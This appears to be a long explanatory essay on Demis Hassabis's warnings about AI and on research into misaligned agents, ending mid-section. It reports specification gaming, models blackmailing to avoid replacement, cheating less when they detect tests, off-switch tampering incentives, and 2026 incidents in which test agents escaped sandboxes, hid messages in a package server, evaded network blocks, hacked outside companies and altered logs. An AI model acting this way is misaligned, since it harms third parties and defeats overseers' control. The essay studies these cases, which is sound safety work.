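In an interview at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis predicted that companies would build powerful agents because agents would be more useful, economically and scientifically. Axios published the interview as *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. If customers value an agent more than a chatbot, a company that refuses to build one loses business to a company that does, so a warning is unlikely to stop anybody. The danger Hassabis saw was still misuse, since agents would be "even more powerful in the wrong hands".

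Two months later, he told Perrigo that his other worry, the "risk from the technology itself," would grow over the next few years as AI became more autonomous and more agent-based. He said people would have to understand what the systems were doing and stay in charge of them, with guardrails that even highly capable, self-improving systems could not move. Self-improvement makes this much harder because engineers can test guardrails only against the systems they have, and a system that improves itself may later have abilities the guardrails were never tested against.

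Perrigo asked him whether AI was likely to seek power and deceive people by default, or whether that was a remote possibility. Hassabis said the risks were unknown. Because winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, disagreed about them, he concluded that nobody knew enough to put a number on the risk and that the right answer was "somewhere in the middle". The disagreement supports the first conclusion much better than the second, since experts can split evenly over a question whose true answer lies at one end. He also saw some evidence that AI might be easier to control than the most pessimistic researchers had expected, though he gave no example, and he still called the risk significant.

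In June 2025, just after Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office work, Hassabis told CNN that he worried more about misuse and about keeping autonomous systems under control than about job losses. Eadicicco and Stewart report in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that he still expected "a huge amount of change" in employment. He thought that new and better jobs would probably replace some of the old ones, as they had after earlier inventions, and that society would need a way to share the gains.

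The conversation at Davos in January 2026 was largely about AI that builds better AI. Amodei, who shared the stage, thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. They could then speed up the development of their successors, which would speed up the next generation. Hassabis said it remained to be seen whether this loop could run without a human. He could imagine it in programming and mathematics, where answers are fairly easy to check. Checking a prediction about a new chemical compound may require a laboratory experiment, and robots and other hardware would slow the process further.

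He added that a self-improving system of this kind would have its own risks, but didn't go into them. One fairly obvious risk comes from removing the person in the loop, who slows the system down but can notice when something has gone wrong. Without that person, a flaw in one generation's goals could pass to the next, and the only systems able to catch it might have the same flaw.

Zanny Minton Beddoes, who moderated, asked whether recent evidence of deception by AI models had changed their minds. Hassabis did not address the evidence. He said he believed in human ingenuity and that technical safety was "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He had just said that this condition might not be met, because separate projects racing each other would find it much harder to make their systems safe.

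He repeated his two worries at the India AI Impact Summit the following month, according to Mugglehead's *Google DeepMind CEO warns of peril* (2026). There he described the second as autonomous systems doing things nobody intended, and called for urgent research, "smart regulation" and international minimum standards. The interview with Abram came a few weeks later.

### How far away is AGI?

Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have changed a lot. Almost two years after Google bought DeepMind, he said that human-level AI was "many decades away", according to the Royal Television Society's report *Will smart machines out-create us?*

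| Date | What he said about AGI | When it would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "many decades away" | 2045 or later, if "many" means at least three |
| March 2022 | would not be very surprised by "the next decade or two" | by 2032 to 2042 |
| April 2025 | "maybe" five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | a 50% chance by the end of the decade | about 2030 |

About ten years passed between the first and last rows, while the expected wait fell by about twenty-five. That explains much of why he sounds more urgent. In 2015 he could recommend an early debate and expect to have decades to act on it.

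The early forecast is a little puzzling, however. Legg said in 2022 that he had always put the odds of AGI at about even for "2030-ish", and Hassabis said in 2024 that DeepMind had begun as a twenty-year project and was on schedule, which also points to 2030. Either Hassabis was less confident than Legg in 2015 or he was being careful in front of a general audience. His latest forecast, an even chance by 2030, is also less precise than it seems. At Davos he also spoke of "my timelines of like five to 10 years away", which from January 2026 would mean 2031 to 2036. The 2030 date is at the early edge of that range.

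His definition of AGI is stricter than many. He complained to Perrigo that others had watered the term down, sometimes to raise money. His test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. At Davos he said AI still lacked this ability to find the right question or theory, and that one or two ingredients might be missing.

This test is too demanding for judging when agents become dangerous, though, because an agent doesn't need Einstein's ability to delete the wrong files or break into a computer. Dangerous agents could therefore arrive well before AGI in his sense, and a forecast of AGI for 2030 is no reason to expect agents to be safe until then.

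### The slower path he would have preferred

In 2025 Hassabis told the Guardian that if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When Abram asked him about this, he described his idea of a CERN-like project, which would have slowed all the later stages of building AGI, perhaps by ten or twenty years in total. This goes well beyond the pause he had discussed with Fry in 2022, which would interrupt the work only near the end.

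AlphaFold is his evidence that people could have had large benefits in the meantime. In a 2021 meeting, his team was planning a service to which scientists would send a protein's sequence and get back its predicted shape, as the field had done for 40 years. Hassabis worked out on his phone that, at perhaps ten seconds per protein, one machine would need about 63 years to predict all of the roughly 200 million proteins known to science, so 63 machines could do it in a year. He proposed skipping the service and predicting them all. DeepMind put the results in a free database, and he says more than three million scientists now use AlphaFold.

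A program like this largely avoids the worry about AI going rogue, because it takes in a sequence and puts out a shape, and people decide what to do next. It does much less to prevent misuse. Hassabis told Perrigo that anyone who inverts the goal of a system for finding cures may get one that finds toxins.

The part about curing cancer is more doubtful. Hassabis himself says that a protein's structure is only a small part of what a drug developer needs to know. A new drug takes about ten years to develop on average, and only around 10% get through all the clinical stages. Isomorphic Labs had 18 or 19 drug programmes under way when he spoke to Abram. Narrow AI may well speed this up, but there is little reason to think a few more years of it would have produced a cure.

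Waiting would also have done harm, and Hassabis himself considers that harm quite serious. In 2025 he told Perrigo that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was on its way. "It's almost like the cavalry," he said. He doubted that people would act together quickly enough on climate change without new technology. If society needs general AI that badly, a delay of ten or twenty years is serious. It is less serious if many of the world's big problems resemble protein folding, with a clear question and plenty of data to learn from, because narrow systems could have solved those anyway.

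### Why it did not happen

Hassabis begins his explanation by saying that he and his colleagues had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before AI could handle language, concepts and abstractions. They were surprised that transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers invented in 2017, were enough with some reinforcement learning (training by reward) added. By 2022, several leading laboratories had language models of roughly similar quality.

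The public's reaction was also a surprise. Hassabis told Abram that people who build a system know its flaws very well, and that his side did not realise how useful others would find a chatbot that still made things up. OpenAI scaled up its model and released ChatGPT as something like a research experiment, and Hassabis says the company did not expect it to go viral either. Google declared a "code red", in Abram's phrase, and Hassabis ended up in charge of all its AI, including the consumer products. Commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China have kept up the pressure since.

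This account is fair but incomplete, because it understates Google's own part in the race. Hassabis told Axios that the company had published almost all of its innovations, including transformers, AlphaGo and "all of the things that the modern industry is built on." "Clearly that makes progress go faster," he said. He meant this as a defence of open science, and it is a good one, but publishing also gave Google's competitors much of what they needed to race against it.

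Hassabis sees some benefits in the faster path: quicker progress, testing that only millions of users can provide, and the chance for people to get used to AI gradually rather than having no AGI one day and AGI the next. His CERN-like project would have needed another way to avoid that shock, because its scientists would have kept general AI in the laboratory until they understood it.

### Competing in a race he regrets

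At Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace would be better for the world. Amodei agreed that he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. Minton Beddoes told them, "Well, you guys can do something about that."

The objection is obvious because Hassabis runs, or at the time ran, one of the few laboratories that could slow the race by slowing down itself. Amodei had already answered it on the same stage. He said that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would leave a competition between companies that he and Hassabis could work out between themselves. Hassabis said that slowing down would need coordination, which was hard. He told Abram that he is a scientist first but also "a pragmatic engineer",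 and that "we have to deal with the world as we find it". For him that means advancing the frontier while being as responsible as possible.

The reply has some force. If DeepMind alone stopped, its competitors would carry on, and one of the more safety-minded people in the industry would have less say in what happened next. But the argument is weaker if DeepMind's efforts make its competitors speed up, and the Davos conversation contained evidence that they do. Hassabis described restoring a "startup mentality" and getting used to shipping models "more and more quickly". Minton Beddoes pointed out that, with Google back near the front, OpenAI had now declared a code red. Google had declared one in response to OpenAI three years earlier.

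The argument also assumes that a responsible person leading the field can keep responsible commitments in place. The clearest test so far is the promise about military use, which did not last. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance from its published AI principles. That spring, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he answered. He said the world had become more dangerous, democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, and capable open models were available to everybody anyway. He maintained that any project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

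Critics have since made the point more strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, calls it "a cautionary tale" that Hassabis sold DeepMind on a condition of this kind and Google then agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from the company, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he spent months asking senior people to defend the old commitment against such weapons, and nearly all declined. This is only his account, and a promise about weapons is different from a safeguard against AI going rogue, but both depend on a company keeping a difficult commitment after circumstances change.

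Sebastian Mallaby thinks attempts to constrain AI companies from outside have fared little better. He interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his biography *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The Wire's review of the book, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, lists the failed experiments in governance that Mallaby describes. They include an independent review panel for DeepMind's health work, OpenAI's nonprofit board, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and Hassabis's dream of a CERN for AI.

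## Why a capable agent might break its limits, and what chess shows about it

Hassabis wants AI systems to have clearly specified goals, and guardrails they can't get around or accidentally break. Researchers have identified several ways this can fail. A stated goal may leave out something important. Training may produce a different goal from the one it rewarded. An agent may also have a reason to keep people from switching it off, whatever its goal. None of these requires malice or consciousness. The evidence is strong for badly stated goals and more mixed for the rest.

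### DeepMind's four kinds of risk

Google DeepMind, Hassabis's laboratory, divides the dangers more finely than he does in the video. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the laboratory's plan for keeping AGI from seriously harming humanity and distinguishes four areas of risk.

| DeepMind's area | What happens | Nearest thing in Hassabis's warning |
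|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Bad actors who cause harm "intentionally" |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI "going rogue" |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | "Accidentally breaching" the guardrails |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | None, though he regrets the commercial race |

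Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. They count an AI as knowing the reason for a harm if that reason lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. A loan program that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned by this definition, though few people would say it had gone rogue. An AI that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has only made a mistake if nobody has told it about the funeral. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether an AI has a will of its own, which is a question the word "rogue" raises.

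Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing in stages and checking actions before they take effect, should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. They think mistakes are most dangerous in military uses, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks, and in research that produces a harmful technology before anyone recognises it as harmful. If they are right, accidental breaches are easier to manage than the others Hassabis wants guardrails to prevent.

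Preventing misalignment may already conflict with preventing misuse in practice. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think this is avoidable in principle, but that avoiding it will also take other measures, especially good governance.

### A goal that leaves something out

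*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as behavior that developers or users did not intend but that scores highly on the measure they chose.

Suppose a company receives 100 complaints a day and tells an agent to close as many as it can. The company wants the agent to solve customers' problems, but it scores the agent by the number of complaints closed because that is easy to count. When the company notices that something is wrong, it starts subtracting two points for each customer who complains again. Suppose also that half of the customers whose complaints the agent closes without solving their problems will complain again.

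| What the agent does | Closed | Solved | Repeat complaints | First score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works through the complaints carefully | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Sends standard replies | 70 | 24 | 23 | 70 | 24 |
| Closes everything unread | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Closes everything and removes the complaint form | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under the first score, closing everything unread gets full marks and solves nothing, while careful work scores lowest. The corrected score equals the number of problems solved for the first three actions, but it relies on customers being able to complain again. An agent that can edit the website can stop them by removing the form. That scores 100 and leaves customers worse off than if the agent had ignored them.

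A weak agent might never find the fourth option. A stronger one considers more actions, including some the designers never thought of when they wrote the score. Greater ability can therefore make the same flawed goal more dangerous.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, tested how often language models do this. They built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only that every task has an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing. It read the checking program and then made up a summary.

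Another setting measures a subtler kind of gaming. A customer service model has to end each conversation with a link that lets the customer rate it. The researchers compared how often the model left out the link for a pleasant simulated customer and for an abusive one. The model might leave it out by mistake with either customer, so they counted only the extra omissions for the abusive one.

Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often.

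The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the model that had gone through additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning gamed the specification more often than its partner, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301%, or about fourfold, in the coding ones. Part of the increase may reflect ability more than inclination, because some of the less trained models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. But companies use this kind of training to make their models more capable, so that explanation is hardly reassuring.

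### A goal that training produced by accident

Even a perfect specification would not be enough. A system can learn a goal that works well throughout training but is wrong in a new situation, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that such a system remains competent, but at something its designers did not want.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded in a game only for collecting a coin. During training, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level usually happened together. The agent learned to go to the end of the level and kept doing so when the coin was no longer there.

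The reward was correct, but it could not distinguish between two goals that led to the same behaviour. A million more levels of the same kind would not have fixed this. The designers would have needed levels with the coin in other places, and they would first have had to realise that its position mattered. Designers of an agent that works with email, money and software have far more such coincidences to think of.

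This differs from plain incompetence. AlphaGo lost its fourth game to Lee Sedol because it misjudged an unusual position, but its play was still directed at winning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that giving a system a better understanding of its surroundings should reduce incompetent behaviour, but may make things worse if the system has learned the wrong goal, because it will plan more competently towards that goal.

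Language models may have a version of the coin problem. In ordinary training, an automated grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that tries to do what they want and a model that tries to please the grader behave alike. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a way to tell them apart. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes the experiment. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In one set, the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other set reversed the two preferences.

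Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish its task. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it mostly did what the grader supposedly rewarded, even though the leaders supposedly wanted otherwise. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. But it comes from one test of a model that is now old, and the researchers deliberately set the grader against the leaders, so the test doesn't show how often the two conflict in real training.

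### Reasons to avoid being stopped

Hassabis's requirement that an AI have "no way" around its guardrails faces a different problem. Almost any task gives an agent a reason to stay on, because it usually can't finish the task if somebody switches it off. Money, information and access to computers are also useful for almost any task. Researchers call such reasons instrumental, because the agent wants these things only as means to something else.

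An agent can have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Suppose an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected score. It gets 100 points for finishing a task and none if its operators stop it. There is a 20% chance that they will, so its expected score is 80. If it can disable the off switch and lose only 5 points for the effort, its expected score rises to 95.

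The designers could subtract 50 points for tampering with the switch. If they always notice, tampering scores 45 and the agent leaves the switch alone. But if they notice only one time in five, the expected penalty is 10 points, so tampering averages 85 and is still the better choice. The same is true whenever they notice less than 30% of the time. The penalty therefore also gives the agent a reason to hide its tampering.

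*The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats human override as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal. It also links this problem to goal misgeneralisation. The agent has a reason to protect the goal it learned, so a harmless instruction is little safeguard if training has produced a different goal.

The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead and pursues a result that stopping it would prevent. A program that answers one question and then finishes has little to gain from staying on. An agent's goal could also include doing what its operators want, and then being stopped would not be a loss. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces the dangerous kind of agent.

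In DeepMind's 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues describe how the different failures could combine. In their example, developers reward a coding AI according to how many of its changes they put into use. It learns to get changes accepted, which isn't quite the same as writing good code. The difference hardly shows while people check its work carefully. The developers come to trust the AI, give it more permissions and check less. It then slips in a security flaw that lets it put its changes into use without review.

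This is a hypothetical case of what they call deceptive alignment, the risk that concerns them most. The AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately takes control away from them to achieve it. They think two of the ingredients are likely, because specification gaming is common and hard to avoid, and AI systems will very probably become able to plan towards many kinds of goals. They are least sure that goal misgeneralisation will produce unwanted long-term goals. They rate this anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on how a model learns and where people use it, and as of April 2025 they had not seen it happen.

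### Experiments on disobedience

Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study is the best-known test of whether models will act against the people they work for. It put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms, where they could read everything and send messages without approval. In the main scenario, nobody tells the model to do anything harmful. It has instructions to serve American interests, but the company is moving towards a more global approach. It reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model later that day.

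The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. In one version, they kept the threat of replacement but gave the model no goal and said that its successor would have the same priorities. In another, they guaranteed that the model would stay in place but kept the conflict over goals, and tested whether it would leak secret defence blueprints to a competitor that claimed to share its goal. The table shows the results for seven of the models, as percentages of 100 runs.

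| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

Without either pressure, the only harmful act was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. So the pressures, rather than access to secrets alone, caused the behaviour.

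GPT-4.1's behaviour fits the instrumental argument well. It used blackmail when being replaced would have defeated its goal, but not when replacement posed no threat to that goal. Claude Opus 4's behaviour fits less well. It used blackmail in 86% of runs even though its successor was supposed to have the same priorities and do the job better, a change that an agent that cared only about the job should have welcomed. Anthropic found that models sometimes distrusted the description of the successor and sometimes asserted that self-preservation was essential. It could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a real tendency towards self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

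Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two of the company's own models more likely to misbehave, and they removed the honest alternatives. For example, employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the rest of the board could not be reached. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often an agent would blackmail somebody in an ordinary office. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But the study shows that the models' safety training did not reliably prevent misbehavior under this kind of pressure.

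Direct instructions helped, but not enough to meet Hassabis's standard. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. An instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced the leak rate from 96% to 75%.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that tests may underestimate the problem. But the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, and a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer.

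A more recent experiment changed the prompt directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2's good results in tests may be harder to trust, though, because it cheated much less when told it was being tested.

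Late in training, one OpenAI model reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. A model may also recognise a safety test but guess wrongly what the test rewards. It might then follow a dangerous instruction because it thinks obedience is the right answer.

In October 2026, Apollo Research reported something closer to the deception that worries DeepMind. While reading records of routine tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its present actions might change future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). For instance, it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. They had not tried to produce such reasoning, and it appeared in tasks that did not mention training.

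A model with bad goals would need this ability in order to keep them by faking good behaviour during training. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so the report shows part of the ability without the harmful aim. The word "occasionally" also leaves unclear how common the reasoning is. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of the model's efforts to work out what would earn reward during reinforcement learning. They want researchers to look for it throughout training, because a test of the finished model might come too late.

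### What chess adds

AlphaZero supports the case for worrying about powerful AI mostly by showing how capable AI can become. It went far beyond human players and found strategies that nobody had taught it, which is a good reason not to expect AI to stop improving when it reaches human level. Shah and colleagues use chess to make this point in DeepMind's safety plan. The best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The program could expect to score 98.8% against Carlsen at his best. They add that programs such as AlphaZero seem to work quite differently from human experts, so the limits of human ability need not apply to them.

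Games also show why such systems are hard to supervise. Suppose a panel of Go professionals had been able to veto AlphaGo's moves. They might well have rejected move 37, which some commentators took for a mistake. If they had learned from that to trust the program, they might have let through its real errors in the fourth game. In Go, the final result shows who was right, but a company that lets an agent reorganise its computer systems may find out only after the damage is done, or never. Shah and colleagues want AI systems to help people judge such decisions, for instance by having one copy of a model point out flaws in another's work.

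The speed of AlphaZero's progress is weaker evidence. AlphaZero learned chess in a day because it could play millions of games in that time, each with a clear result. An agent learning to run a business can't get that much practice so quickly. Shah and colleagues expect general AI ability to rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though it could still rise very fast in calendar time if AI takes over the research.

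The chess data are slight evidence against that last possibility. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by Erdil and colleagues of r, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. In a simple model where AI does the research and the supply of computers is fixed, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1. The estimate for computer chess, where the data are best, is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 can't be ruled out. The middle estimates for several other fields were above 1, but they were also inconclusive.

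AlphaZero provides no evidence about disobedience. Its goal was exact, because winning at chess is all anyone wanted from it. It also played the same game after training as during it, so a wrongly learned goal had little opportunity to show up. Its guardrails were perfect, because it could not make an illegal move however strong it became. They meet Hassabis's "no way" standard, but only because the rules of chess settle in advance which moves are allowed. Nobody can list the allowed actions in advance for an agent with general access to a computer. AlphaZero also had no move that would edit the score, disable its opponent or stop an engineer from switching it off.

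In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told language-model agents to beat a strong chess engine, and the agents sometimes tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. AlphaZero had played the same game, but these agents could also act outside the board, so the instruction to win no longer captured everything people meant by it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite this experiment and a similar one by Malmqvist, which used tic-tac-toe, as demonstrations of specification gaming, though they describe both as toy settings.

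A reasonable objection to the chess experiment is that the tampering shows how an agent handles an impossible or ambiguous task, and that a clearer prompt would solve the problem. A language model has almost no chance of beating a strong engine fairly, so an order to win may seem to permit other methods. A person given the same order might ask whether the usual rules applied.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried both remedies on their own tasks. They first gave models an honest way out of tasks that had no proper solution. In the setting with the empty file, telling models to skip anything they could not do cut gaming below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The option worked less well in two programming settings where one test required a wrong answer. For several models there, it made no difference or slightly increased gaming.

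They then told models not to use the specific trick. This reduced gaming for every model but Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed the tasks anyway. Gaming fell almost to zero in a setting where models could reach a sales target by recording invalid sales, but only a little in the programming settings. So the objection is partly right, since careful instructions prevent much of this behaviour. But the researchers knew which trick to forbid because they had designed the tasks around it. They expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where developers don't know all the tricks in advance.

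## Summer 2026: AI agents break into real systems

In March 2026, Hassabis estimated that the danger of AI going rogue was two to four years away. Four months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
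| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins, the earliest from April |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model it was testing |
| 5 August | Meta confirms a break-in |
| **28 August** | **ChessBase posts the Hassabis video** |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth break-in, from January |
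| 18 September | News reports describe three break-ins by Google's Gemini |
| 26 September | Axios reports that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents |

Anyone who watched the video on the day ChessBase posted it had already had six weeks of such news.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write a working attack on a software flaw. To measure their full capabilities, OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internal server called Artifactory, and they escaped through that server.

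OpenAI's later technical report begins two months earlier, with training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to trick Artifactory into fetching the files, which failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database, deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the package server became a message board. By 26 May, partly using information from the board, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet.

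One OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents already had administrator control of the server by then, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it went down. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the login the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

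Agents were back on the internet the next day, now hiding their messages in folder names. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from connecting, and the agent got past them by exploiting Artifactory again. Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests. They found Hugging Face users' access keys exposed on the public internet, shared them on the message board, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

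Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out after two days. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were, and reported it to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network only on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. It linked the activity to the break-in on 20 July and went public on 21 July. The agents had also used four accounts on other services, one as a relay and another to store data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

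The agents did all this to cheat on a test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, and they took test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Some of the tasks may have had no honest solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they worked. Persistence makes agents useful on hard problems, but here it kept them searching after they had run out of permitted approaches.

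OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could not see, so it exploited a flaw to reach where the library was stored and copied it. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed it. Both earned a reward, which made such tricks more likely in future. This was specification gaming that exploited real computer systems. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in.

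The agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the programs that graded them by erasing or altering their own records. OpenAI says these attempts did not change the logs that its graders and monitors saw, and it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. The agents were trying to deceive the grading system to get a test score, which is very different from pursuing the secret long-term goal that DeepMind's researchers worry about most.

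### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. The two victims it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed the break-ins.

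Each test was a standard "capture the flag" exercise, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. As at OpenAI, the safeguards included with the public models were off.

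One fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company instead and attacked it. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but carried on, in some runs because it assumed the company must be part of the exercise.

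Claude Mythos 5 read a document, part of the fiction, that told employees to install a Python package that did not exist. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, and wait for the target to install it. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number and failed, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the company's database.

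An internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application with well-known techniques. It stopped by itself after concluding that the application was real and unrelated to the exercise.

The fourth case came to light in August, while Anthropic was collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

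Hassabis wanted guardrails that a system could neither circumvent nor accidentally breach. OpenAI's agents circumvented theirs by finding flaws that nobody knew about. Anthropic's cases began as accidental breaches, because Claude went through a connection that people had left open. Whether they stayed accidental depends on how the models interpreted the evidence that they had left the simulation.

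### Why Anthropic changed its assessment

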